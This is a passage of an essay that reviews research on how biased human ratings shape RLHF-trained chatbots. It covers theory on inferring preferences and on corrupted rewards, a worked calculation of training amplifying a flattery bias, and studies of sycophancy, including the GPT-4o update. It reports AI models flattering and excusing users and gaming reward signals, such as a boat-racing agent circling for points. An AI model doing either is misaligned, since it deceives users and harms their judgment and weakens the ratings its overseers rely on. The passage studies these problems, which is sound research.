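One commenter replied that nobody has to accept every program. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to measure, but you can ask for a taller one. Likewise, if you ask for a program that finishes and get one you can't understand, you can send it back and ask for another. Leike similarly says that people would have to throw out code that an AI can't justify with evidence, even though some of it would have worked.

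A defender of Wentworth's post answered that an adversary will look for cases that fool both the judge and the judge's tests. You can send back a pile that looks borderline, but you will keep a shorter one that looks a foot tall. The first commenter thought that AI assistants could help, because a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. The defender was less sure, writing that if some flaws are hard to recognize even then, "I would usually expect to not notice them", so it is only weak evidence of their rarity that nobody has seen many. The commenter suggested looking at cases where the facts eventually become known. For example, someone who doubts that a security hole is real can watch an attacker use it.

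This works well for software, but the go-between can't settle the quarrel by watching an attack. Asking again helps only if the judge doubts the answers that are wrong. Aristotle's weak-willed person might, and so might a go-between who winces at the honest answer. But a go-between who sincerely believes that telling the secret was a kindness won't doubt the excuse. They will instead think it's wrong to say they must apologize, and send that answer back.

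Suppose a chatbot writes honest answers and excuses equally often. The go-between accepts 80% of the excuses but only 20% of the honest answers, and asks again after each rejection. The go-between will end up with an excuse 80% of the time, compared with 50% if the first answer were always accepted.

Pointing out the mistake may not help much either, since many of Pronin and colleagues' students denied their own bias just after reading about it. This difficulty comes up once in the discussion under Wentworth's post. The defender had cited unreliable juries as evidence that ordinary people can't always follow a sound argument, even when a lawyer explains what is wrong with the other side's case. Another commenter suggested that jurors may understand how they are supposed to decide and choose to decide some other way, in which case a clearer explanation from the lawyer wouldn't change their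 verdict.

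## What a machine learns from a systematically wrong judge

A juror who misunderstands the law can return the same verdict as one who ignores it. Similarly, developers who record only which answer a person picked can't tell why the person picked it. Mathematical work since 2017 shows how little a machine can infer from such records when the person errs in a consistent direction, and what happens when developers train on them anyway.

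### One choice, two explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine a machine that observes how a person behaves and tries to work out what the person wants. They describe the person with two functions. The reward *R* gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner *p* turns those wants into behavior, and it includes all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. If π stands for the behavior, meaning what the person would do in each situation, then

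*p*(*R*) = π.

The machine can observe a person's behavior π, but not the planner *p* or the reward *R* that produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any behavior, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. For example, someone who eats sweets all day may love them, or may hate them and be hopeless at avoiding them.

Reversing both functions causes a more specific problem. Let −*R* be the reward with the sign of every number changed. Let −*p* be the planner that changes the sign of whatever reward it receives and then does what *p* would do. The two changes cancel:

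(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose the go-between can pick a frank answer or an excusing one. *R* scores the frank answer 1 and the excusing answer 0, and *p* picks the answer with the higher score, which is the frank one. Under −*R*, the frank answer scores −1 and the excusing answer 0, so this judge prefers to be excused. But −*p* picks the answer with the lower score, which is again the frank one.

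| What the judge wants | How the judge chooses | Answer picked |
|---|---|---|
| Frankness (*R*) | Picks what they want most (*p*) | Frank |
| Excuses (−*R*) | Picks what they want least (−*p*) | Frank |
| Excuses (−*R*) | Picks what they want most (*p*) | Excusing |
| Frankness (*R*) | Picks what they want least (−*p*) | Excusing |

The last two judges are exaggerated versions of Aristotle's vicious person and his weak-willed one. A chatbot that gave people what they wanted would excuse the vicious judge and be frank with the weak-willed one, but both chose the same answer. Watching them for longer won't help the machine tell them apart, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking the judges what they really wanted won't help either, because their replies are just more behavior, and a judge who reverses everything would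 reverse those too.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less far-fetched example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think, given the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. We would normally find out which goal she has by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such conclusions already rely on many assumptions about people.

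### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

When many explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*) takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two programs are almost the same length.

Some absurd explanations are even simpler. The person may want nothing and simply behave this way, may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do, or may want the opposite of everything they do and fail every time. Written as a program, each of these explanations is barely longer than a description of the behavior. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because it has to generate the behavior.

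The explanation we would accept is probably longer, because it has to say how strong each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that the acceptable explanation is longer but don't prove it. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation was very short.

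To get any further, the machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people want, or what counts as a mistake, that nobody can derive from observation alone. Aristotle made one when he treated regret as the mark of a weak-willed person. We can observe that someone regrets an action, but we have to assume that the regret shows what they wanted.

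People often agree about who is being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some normative assumptions. This helps a developer who wants to build those assumptions into a machine, unless the assumptions are corrupt. The Germans Caesar described, for example, presumably would not have seen a raid across the border as a lapse to regret.

The theorem implies that data alone can't prevent a machine from inferring the reverse of what people value, though it doesn't imply that the machine will do so. RLHF usually guards against this error by assuming that people tend to choose what they value more and otherwise make random mistakes. A critic who believes that human judgment is corrupted would dispute that assumption.

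### When the reward signal is wrong

A machine may also receive a reward directly and have to determine whether it is reliable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) begins with cases such as an AI that learned to score highly in a boat-racing game by going in circles and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

In their model, each situation *s* has a true reward *R*(*s*) between 0 and 1. A corruption function *C* may change it, so the machine receives *C*(*s*, *R*(*s*)) instead. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the machine collects than it could have if it had known *R*. They prove that if the corruption can take any form, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy.

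Suppose a machine can give a flattering answer, which scores 1, or a frank one, which scores 0, and these scores are either exactly right or exactly reversed. If the machine flatters a fraction *f* of the time, its average loss per answer is 1 − *f* if the scores are right and *f* if they are reversed. One of those losses is always at least a half, and the worst possible loss is 1. The machine can guarantee an average loss of only a half by flipping a coin, but then it is ignoring the scores.

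The general proof works in the same way. For every possible world there is a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 − *R*(*s*) and the corruption hides the difference, so the machine receives the same signals in both. Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since they allow the signal to have no connection with the truth. They take it as a reason to be precise about which kinds of corruption are possible.

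Everitt and colleagues show that a machine designed to account for corrupted rewards and maximize the true reward can still do almost as badly as possible when only two situations are corrupt. This is because in ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learns the reward of a situation only by being in it. They imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. The robot gets readings about the shower only while standing in it, so nothing contradicts the false reading.

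The robot can learn more if it can get reports about a situation while it is somewhere else. Suppose there are two situations, at most one of them corrupt, and the robot gets reports on both from each. If the reports agree that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, they must be right, because a wrong value would mean that both situations were corrupt. If the robot could get a report on each situation only from that situation, it could not tell whether the first was corrupt, the second was, or neither was. Everitt and colleagues prove that a machine can learn every true reward if each situation is visible either from one known to be safe or from more than 2*q* situations, where *q* is the largest number that could be corrupt. If at most three situations are corrupt, for example, reports from seven are enough, because at least four will be right.

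The go-between, reading the two answers just after the quarrel, is like the robot in the shower. A stranger can report on the quarrel from outside it, and so could the go-between a month earlier. Everitt and colleagues think that stories are a good source of such reports, because a story can describe any situation from almost anywhere. (Nathan's story of the lamb worked on David for much the same reason.)

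This remedy assumes that the corruption depends on where the reporter is, not on what the report is about. Everitt and colleagues consider this assumption natural for faulty sensors but say irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably need different ones. For example, a shared custom looks honorable from every position in the society that has it. The machine also needs a limit on how many situations are corrupt. Without that limit, it can't tell a world where every report is right from one where they are all wrong in the same way.

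### How 62% becomes 99%

RLHF can make a model more biased than the people who rated its answers. Let a frank answer be worth 1 and a flattering answer 0. The raters add 1.5 to flattery, so they respond as if the flattering answer were worth 1.5 and the frank one 1. The Bradley–Terry formula, which is the usual way to turn such values into choices, gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

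P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Here *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the values the rater perceives, and e is about 2.718. If the two values are equal, the rater picks A half the time. In this example the perceived value of flattery is 0.5 higher, so raters choose it 62% of the time.

The reward model uses the same formula in reverse to find the scores that best fit the raters' choices. A 62% preference for flattery implies a lead of 0.5. That lead fits the raters' choices perfectly, but it is off by 1.5 as a measure of how much better the flattering answer is. More data won't reveal the mistake, because unbiased raters would make the same choices if flattery really were better by 0.5.

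Next, the developer trains the language model to score highly, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behavior. Suppose it flatters half the time at first. If *f* is how often it flatters after training and λ is the strength of the penalty, ideal training chooses the *f* that maximizes

1.5*f* + 1(1 − *f*) − λ[*f* ln(*f*/0.5) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *f*)/0.5)].

The first two terms are the average score. The part in square brackets, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved. It is zero when *f* is 0.5 and grows as *f* moves away in either direction. At the maximum, a tiny change in *f* makes no difference to the total, which gives

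0.5 = λ ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)), and so *f*/(1 − *f*) = e^(0.5/λ).

When λ is 0.25, the right-hand side is e², or about 7.4, so the model flatters 88% of the time. When λ is 0.1, it is e⁵, or about 148, so the model flatters 99% of the time.

| | Before training | After training, λ = 0.25 | After training, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model flatters | 50% | 88% | 99% |
| Average score from the reward model | 1.25 | 1.44 | 1.50 |
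| Average true value | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

A developer who tracked only the reward model's score would think that training was going well.

The same calculation works for any number of possible answers. If π₀(*y*) is the probability that the model gave answer *y* before training, the probability afterwards is

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/λ) / *Z*,

where *r*(*y*) is the score of the answer and *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, this multiplies the model's starting odds of flattering by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/λ. When λ is 0.25, that power is four. The effect is the same as if the developer had asked panels of four independent raters and kept only the unanimous verdicts. Like Condorcet's majorities, such panels magnify whichever way the raters lean.

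Training doesn't amplify every bias. If the raters added nothing to the flattering answer's score, they would choose the frank answer 73% of the time, and the model trained with λ at 0.25 would be frank 98% of the time. If they added 0.9, they would choose the frank answer 52% of the time, and the model would be frank 60% of the time. The bias does the most damage when it is larger than the real difference between the answers, because raters then choose the worse answer more often.

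The result also depends on the model's starting behavior. A model that flattered 1% of the time before training would flatter 7% of the time afterward with λ at 0.25, and 60% with λ at 0.1. A strong penalty protects good behavior the model already has, but it also makes bad behavior harder to correct.

Everitt and colleagues suggest another way to optimize less hard: picking at random among the situations that score above some threshold instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. If good situations are plentiful and the machine can stay in any situation it likes, the average loss is at most 1 − (1 − √*c*)², where *c* is the share of situations that are corrupt. That is about 0.06 when one situation in a thousand is corrupt, but 0.69 when one in five is. The method therefore works well against rare faults but guarantees little against a bias that affects a large share of the questions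 people ask.

### When rater bias makes a model more sycophantic

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same two formulas to work out in general when training increases sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed. It proves that agreement increases exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(*r*/λ) among the answers the model gave before training. For gentle training, this condition simplifies to whether agreeing answers score higher, on average, than correcting ones.

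They then trace the scores back to the raters. For each pair with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, then average these values over all such pairs. If Bradley–Terry describes the raters correctly, the reward model scores the agreeing answer higher on average exactly when this mean log-odds is positive.

Because this is an average of logarithms, strong preferences count for much more than weak ones. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten. In the tenth, the correction is so good that they prefer the agreeing answer only 1% of the time. The average is slightly negative, so the reward model gives correction the higher average score, even though raters lean toward agreement in most pairs. When training is strong, however, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores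 can outweigh that lower average and lead the trained model to agree more often.

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can fit any pattern, and training that finds the exact optimum. Real systems meet none of these conditions, so the researchers also tested publicly available reward models. Their prompts were questions with known answers in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

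So these reward models favored the truth on most prompts, which is better than the flattery example suggests. But the questions were factual, and a user who is wrong about a fact usually has less at stake than the go-between.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest that a rater may prefer an agreeing answer because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, they conjecture, models trained on people's ratings of answers to their own questions should be more sycophantic than models trained on independent raters' judgments. They haven't tested this, but it fits the evidence that people judge strangers' conduct more severely than their own.

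The proposed fix is to subtract just enough from the score of agreeing answers to stop agreement from rising. In the flattery example, the penalty is 0.5, which would leave the model flattering half the time, as it did before training. But the penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. That may be easy for a question about geography, but for the go-between's quarrel it requires the same judgment that is in doubt.

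### Predictable errors and noisy labels

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that errors like these could be fatal. His list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, says in point 20 that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research organization where Yudkowsky works.)

A program that predicts people's ratings will do better if it learns their regular errors. The best predictor therefore gives high scores to outputs that fool people into approving them, and an AI that maximized those scores would look for such outputs. Yudkowsky concludes that if an AI perfectly learned and perfectly maximized the rewards people assign, it would kill them.

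The first part of this argument is hard to dispute, because "add 1.5 for flattery" is a short and accurate description of the raters in the flattery example, and any good reward model will learn it. The conclusion requires much more, including an AI that pursues high ratings for their own sake and has the power to get them by force. But a developer can worry about the first part without accepting the conclusion, since a model that excuses everyone does harm even if it never kills anyone.

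One reply is that neural networks can learn even when most of their training labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one. Their best network still identified over 90% of new digits correctly. If networks can learn despite that much error, perhaps biased ratings would make an AI only slightly worse.

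The network succeeded because the correct label was still the most common one, though only just. There are ten digits, so a random label is right a tenth of the time. With 100 random labels for each correct one, about 11 of every 101 labels were right and about 10 named each of the wrong digits. The wrong labels were spread so evenly that they roughly canceled out. The network needed more data as the correct label's lead shrank. Reaching 90% accuracy took 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each, and 10,000 with fifty.

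Rolnick and colleagues also tested biased errors, making some wrong digits more common than others. The networks performed well until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one. The experiments therefore support the reply for random errors and for bias too weak to make a wrong label the most common. They don't support it for raters who choose flattery 62% of the time, because the wrong label is then the most common one, and a larger dataset would only make the network more confident in it.

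Rolnick and colleagues also assumed that labeling errors might depend on which digit an image showed but not on anything else about the image, and that nobody was trying to fool the network. Neither assumption holds when a chatbot is trained on human ratings, because raters' errors depend on the wording of the answer, and training makes whatever wording earns a high score more common.

Tyre and Wentworth (2023), in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, discuss whether biased ratings are catastrophic. Tyre asks why it should matter that a reward model is a little off in a predictable direction. Wentworth answers that it wouldn't matter if the model were only a little off everywhere, but he thinks human ratings are spectacularly wrong in some cases and that an AI optimizing them will end up in those cases. Tyre recalls trying, at 20, to read as many pages a day as possible and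 drifting toward lighter books. The page count may have been a reasonable measure of reading until it began to influence which books Tyre chose.

Tyre suggests that an AI might learn simple rules early on, such as not hurting people, before it can model its raters in detail, and that it might keep those rules. Wentworth replies that an AI that pursues high ratings gets more reward whenever the ratings diverge in training from what they are supposed to measure. Neither argument settles how strong the pressure to pursue ratings is in practice, because that depends on how often the two diverge and on what the model had already learned.

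### How much more data would help

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, calculates how much a developer could still lose after collecting a given number of comparisons. Raters are biased on a share α of questions and choose at random on the rest. There are two possible worlds, which disagree about the right answers to the biased questions. In one, raters choose the truly better answer to those questions with probability ½ + ε, and in the other with probability ½ − ε. The developer collects *n* comparisons without knowing which world this is. Whatever method the developer uses, the expected loss in at least one of the worlds is at least

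(γ/4) e^(−*n*ακ), where κ = 4ε atanh(2ε).

Here γ is the value lost by training for the wrong world, and κ measures how much one comparison on a biased question is expected to reveal about which world is the actual one. For small ε, κ is about 8ε². The function atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. If raters are biased on 5% of questions and ε is 0.1, the guaranteed loss is 17% of γ after 100 comparisons and 0.4% after 1,000.

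Gaikwad's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins", is stronger than the formula supports. A bound that shrinks toward zero shows that learning may be slow when biased questions are rare or the bias is slight, not that learning is impossible. The result also assumes that the bias stays the same size and always affects the same questions.

But the setup seems to justify a bleaker conclusion than the formula. Suppose frankness is better in the first world and raters choose it 60% of the time. In the second, flattery is better but raters choose it only 40% of the time, so they again choose frankness 60% of the time. The developer gets the same data in both worlds, just as in the mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues. Gaikwad's calculation treats each comparison as showing whether the rater chose the truly better answer, which the developer can't observe. The loss is at least as large as the formula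 implies, but extra comparisons wouldn't reduce it.

Gaikwad also considers giving the developer a tool that flags the biased questions. With the same figures, the developer could then concentrate on those questions and reduce the expected loss to 1% of γ with about 4,600 comparisons. The same difficulty remains, because the developer would know which questions the raters were biased on but not the direction of the bias.

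If the developer knew the direction of the bias, it would do much less harm. Raters who choose the wrong answer 62% of the time are as informative as raters who choose the right one 62% of the time, because the developer can reverse their verdicts. But to find the direction, the developer needs the right answers to at least some of the biased questions, and the same raters can't supply them. For the go-between's quarrel, strangers might. For an error that everybody shares, the developer would need some other source, such as a prediction that events can prove wrong.

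## Experiments with people judging AI answers, 2023 to 2026

The flattery example used imaginary raters, who chose the flattering answer 62% of the time. Since 2023, researchers have studied what real people choose. Some of the mistakes they found lean in one direction, as the argument from corrupted judgment predicts. Others happen because people don't know the facts or rate the same answer differently at different times.

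### False beliefs and persuasive answers

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train its chatbots. They used GPT-4 to label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as politeness and truthfulness, and calculated which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points.

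The researchers then compared flattering answers with truthful ones. They collected 266 misconceptions, from the claim that vaccines are dangerous to the claim that the sun is yellow when seen from space. For each one, they imagined a user who believed it and prepared a short correction, a correction with an explanation, and an answer that agreed with the user. The agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so it was unusually persuasive. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored it above the short correction 95% of the time. The correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

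Crowdworkers also compared answers that agreed with a user's false belief against answers that corrected it and explained why. Five people judged each pair. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user who held the false belief, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. People gain little from believing that the sun is yellow, so these mistakes seem to come from a lack of expertise, and raters who could look things up would presumably make fewer of them.

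Ratings are only one source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

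OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. The users seemed to like it. Other tests also looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had approved.

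OpenAI used people's approval both to train the model and to check it. If users lean toward agreeable answers, the check can't detect the agreeableness that the training caused. This wasn't a controlled experiment, however, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment.

The episode also counts in favor of human judgment, since expert testers noticed something wrong before the release and OpenAI recognized the problem within days of it, partly from user feedback. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels just after reading one answer, and the same person may think less of the chatbot after a week of constant praise.

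### How often chatbots take the user's side

The closest test of corrupted moral evaluation comes from a study by Cheng and colleagues, the final version of which *Science* published in March 2026. They first compared 11 AI models with people. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human replies endorsed what the asker had done or planned 39% of the time. The models' rate was higher by 48, apparently in percentage points, which would make it about 87%. The human replies came from professional columnists and the most popular answers on Reddit, so they may be blunter than what most people would tell a friend.

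Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had decided the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In one case quoted by The Decoder, someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top human reply said the lack of cans meant visitors should take their trash with them, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

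The 51% doesn't show by itself that the models lean toward flattery. Readers had condemned every one of these writers, so any disagreement with the readers had to favor the writer, and random verdicts would have cleared about half of them. A third collection has the same problem. It contains 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. The general requests are better evidence of a lean toward flattery, because people endorsed some of those actions and not others.

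In these comparisons, people writing to a stranger about a quarrel flatter much less than chatbots do, and strangers on a forum can supply some of the right answers that the people in the quarrel don't. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum has its own norms and biases, but their results held up when they used online crowdworkers' judgments instead.

### What excuses did to the people who got them

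Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Each participant got either flattering advice, which endorsed what they had done, or critical advice, which disapproved of it. In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they were the writer of a post that the forum had condemned but GPT-4o had excused, and they read a single reply. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. (The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues had only the first and third experiments. The second, which told some participants that a person had written the reply, was new.)

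The table gives the estimated effect of getting flattering rather than critical advice, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like wording | Imagined conflict, adviser labeled human or AI | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
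| Rating of the advice's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

People who were given excuses became more confident and less willing to apologize or change their behavior. They also thought the advice was better, trusted the adviser more, and were more inclined to come back. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering advice.

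Without a neutral group, nobody can tell how much of this difference comes from flattery making people worse and how much from criticism making them better. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read replies meant to be neutral as approval. Still, the critical advice seems to have influenced people even though they liked it less, unlike Kierkegaard's learner, who can't recognize the truth even when someone states it.

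It is harder to say whether the quality ratings were mistaken. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues had asked for ambiguous conflicts, and the critical chatbot faulted what the participant had done. A participant who had behaved well therefore had good reason to rate it lower. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of mistaken ratings, because forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and participants still rated the reply that sided with the writer higher.

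Even there, participants may have been persuaded rather than corrupted. Each saw only one kind of advice, and someone who believes a convincing excuse will rate it highly. A stranger might do the same, just as Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers sometimes chose a convincing falsehood about science. Showing the same replies to people who were not playing the part of the writer would test this. None of the three experiments did so, and their results therefore don't show whether participants wanted an excuse or just failed to see through one.

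Two other explanations, that people simply dislike a cold adviser and that they put too much faith in computers, look weaker. A warm or machine-like style made no significant difference to the quality ratings or to how participants judged themselves. Participants trusted the adviser less when they thought it was an AI, but the advice affected their view of the conflict just as much. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which again raises Aristotle's problem of how to find a wise adviser. In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

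The preference for flattery was also modest. Participants in the live chats rated the flattering chatbot about 9% higher, which implies that they still gave the critical one around 5 out of 7. A preference of that size can matter a good deal once training amplifies it, but participants still found some value in honest criticism. They also never saw the two kinds of advice side by side, as the go-between does. Seeing both might help people recognize the excuse, or it might just make the excuse easier to choose.

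Participants who only imagined a conflict preferred the flattering advice at least as strongly as people discussing their own lives, even though they had no friendship at risk. This result doesn't fit the view that judgment fails mainly where the judge has something to lose. The experiments differed in other ways too, including that one used a single reply and the other an eight-round conversation. But taking someone's side in imagination may be enough to bias a judge, which would be a problem for developers who ask paid raters to put themselves in the user's place.

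### Users, role-players and annotators

Anthropic collected its comparisons in roughly that way, by asking crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares this dataset, HH-RLHF, with two others. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website vote between answers that usually come from different models. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study how people's values differ, annotators from five countries choose among four answers.

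An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points. Ties, which were the most common result in all three datasets, don't count.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
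| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Low-stakes claims | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Overall, raters preferred agreement only weakly, and some of that preference is harmless because users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people don't generally teach models to flatter. The Chatbot Arena results, however, largely fit the argument from corrupted judgment. Voters there favored agreement more strongly when the user's moral claim was wrong than when a factual claim was right (+14.2), and more strongly when the stakes were high. But the crowdworkers who were role-playing favored agreement less when the stakes were higher, and the Community Alignment annotators slightly penalized answers that endorsed a bad moral claim.

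This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who rate answers to their own questions reward sycophancy more than independent raters do. It doesn't prove the conjecture, because the datasets also differ in their questions, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers. For example, if a better model was also more agreeable, Chatbot Arena's voters could have chosen it for its other merits.

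The grader is another weakness. It matched human labels about 92% of the time in two checks, and two other graders produced results in the same overall direction. But calling a moral claim invalid is itself a moral judgment. If the grader and the people who checked it share a prejudice with the voters, answers that endorse that prejudice will count as appropriate agreement. The audit is therefore better at detecting users who favor themselves than errors that everybody makes.

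### Ratings that change from one occasion to the next

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't express a real preference, not even a biased or uninformed one. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. One of them gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for essentially the same thing. For pairs of requests with the same meaning, 71% of people's ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% differed by more than 30.

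Nobody has a motive to rate a greeting at 10 one day and 100 another, so mistakes like this are closer to random error than to corruption. Pooling many people's ratings should remove most of them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some will remain because the inconsistent raters also leaned in one direction, rating requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent raters did. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

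Part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the rating scale itself. A person who rates almost everything above 85 will look consistent because their ratings have no room to differ by 15 points. The study also had no independent measure of harm, so the consistent raters may have been too strict. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

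They also point out that consistency checks can't catch people who consistently apply an unusual understanding of a criterion. Nor can these checks catch the most serious kind of corrupted judgment. Aristotle's vicious person, who is confident and feels no regret, would pass such a check more easily than the weak-willed person, who changes his mind when the craving passes. A developer who kept only the most consistent raters might therefore give firm prejudices more influence.

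Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people remember what they chose. Fifty participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. Four times for each participant, the page that asked for an explanation presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

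Choice blindness suggests that many of the choices recorded in RLHF are weakly held. It doesn't make them wrong, since in ordinary RLHF nobody swaps the answers and the developer records what the rater clicked. But it does weaken one obvious remedy for corrupted judgment, asking raters for their reasons and discarding choices made for bad reasons, because someone who can sincerely defend a choice they never made can presumably defend a self-serving one too.

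Moral views seem firmer. Wu cites earlier experiments in which researchers reversed people's stated moral and political attitudes, and people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals. A go-between who had chosen the excuse would probably notice if the next page said they had chosen the demand for an apology. Their judgment would then be more stable than the judgments of Wu's participants, but no more accurate.

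Wu also trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons after reversing some of the choices at random. Reversing 16% of the choices halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers for a small model, and reversing 33% did so for a larger one. The usual test of a reward model, how often it picks the answer people preferred, showed little of this damage at first. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when a tenth of the choices were reversed, and to chance when half were. Random inconsistency therefore weakens what a reward model learns, eventually to nothing, whereas a strong enough bias teaches it to prefer the wrong answer.

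### Moral reasoning by AI and by people

In other experiments, people with no stake in a case compared moral reasoning by an AI and by humans. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best written by 68 philosophy students. Participants didn't know that an AI was involved, and only seven guessed.

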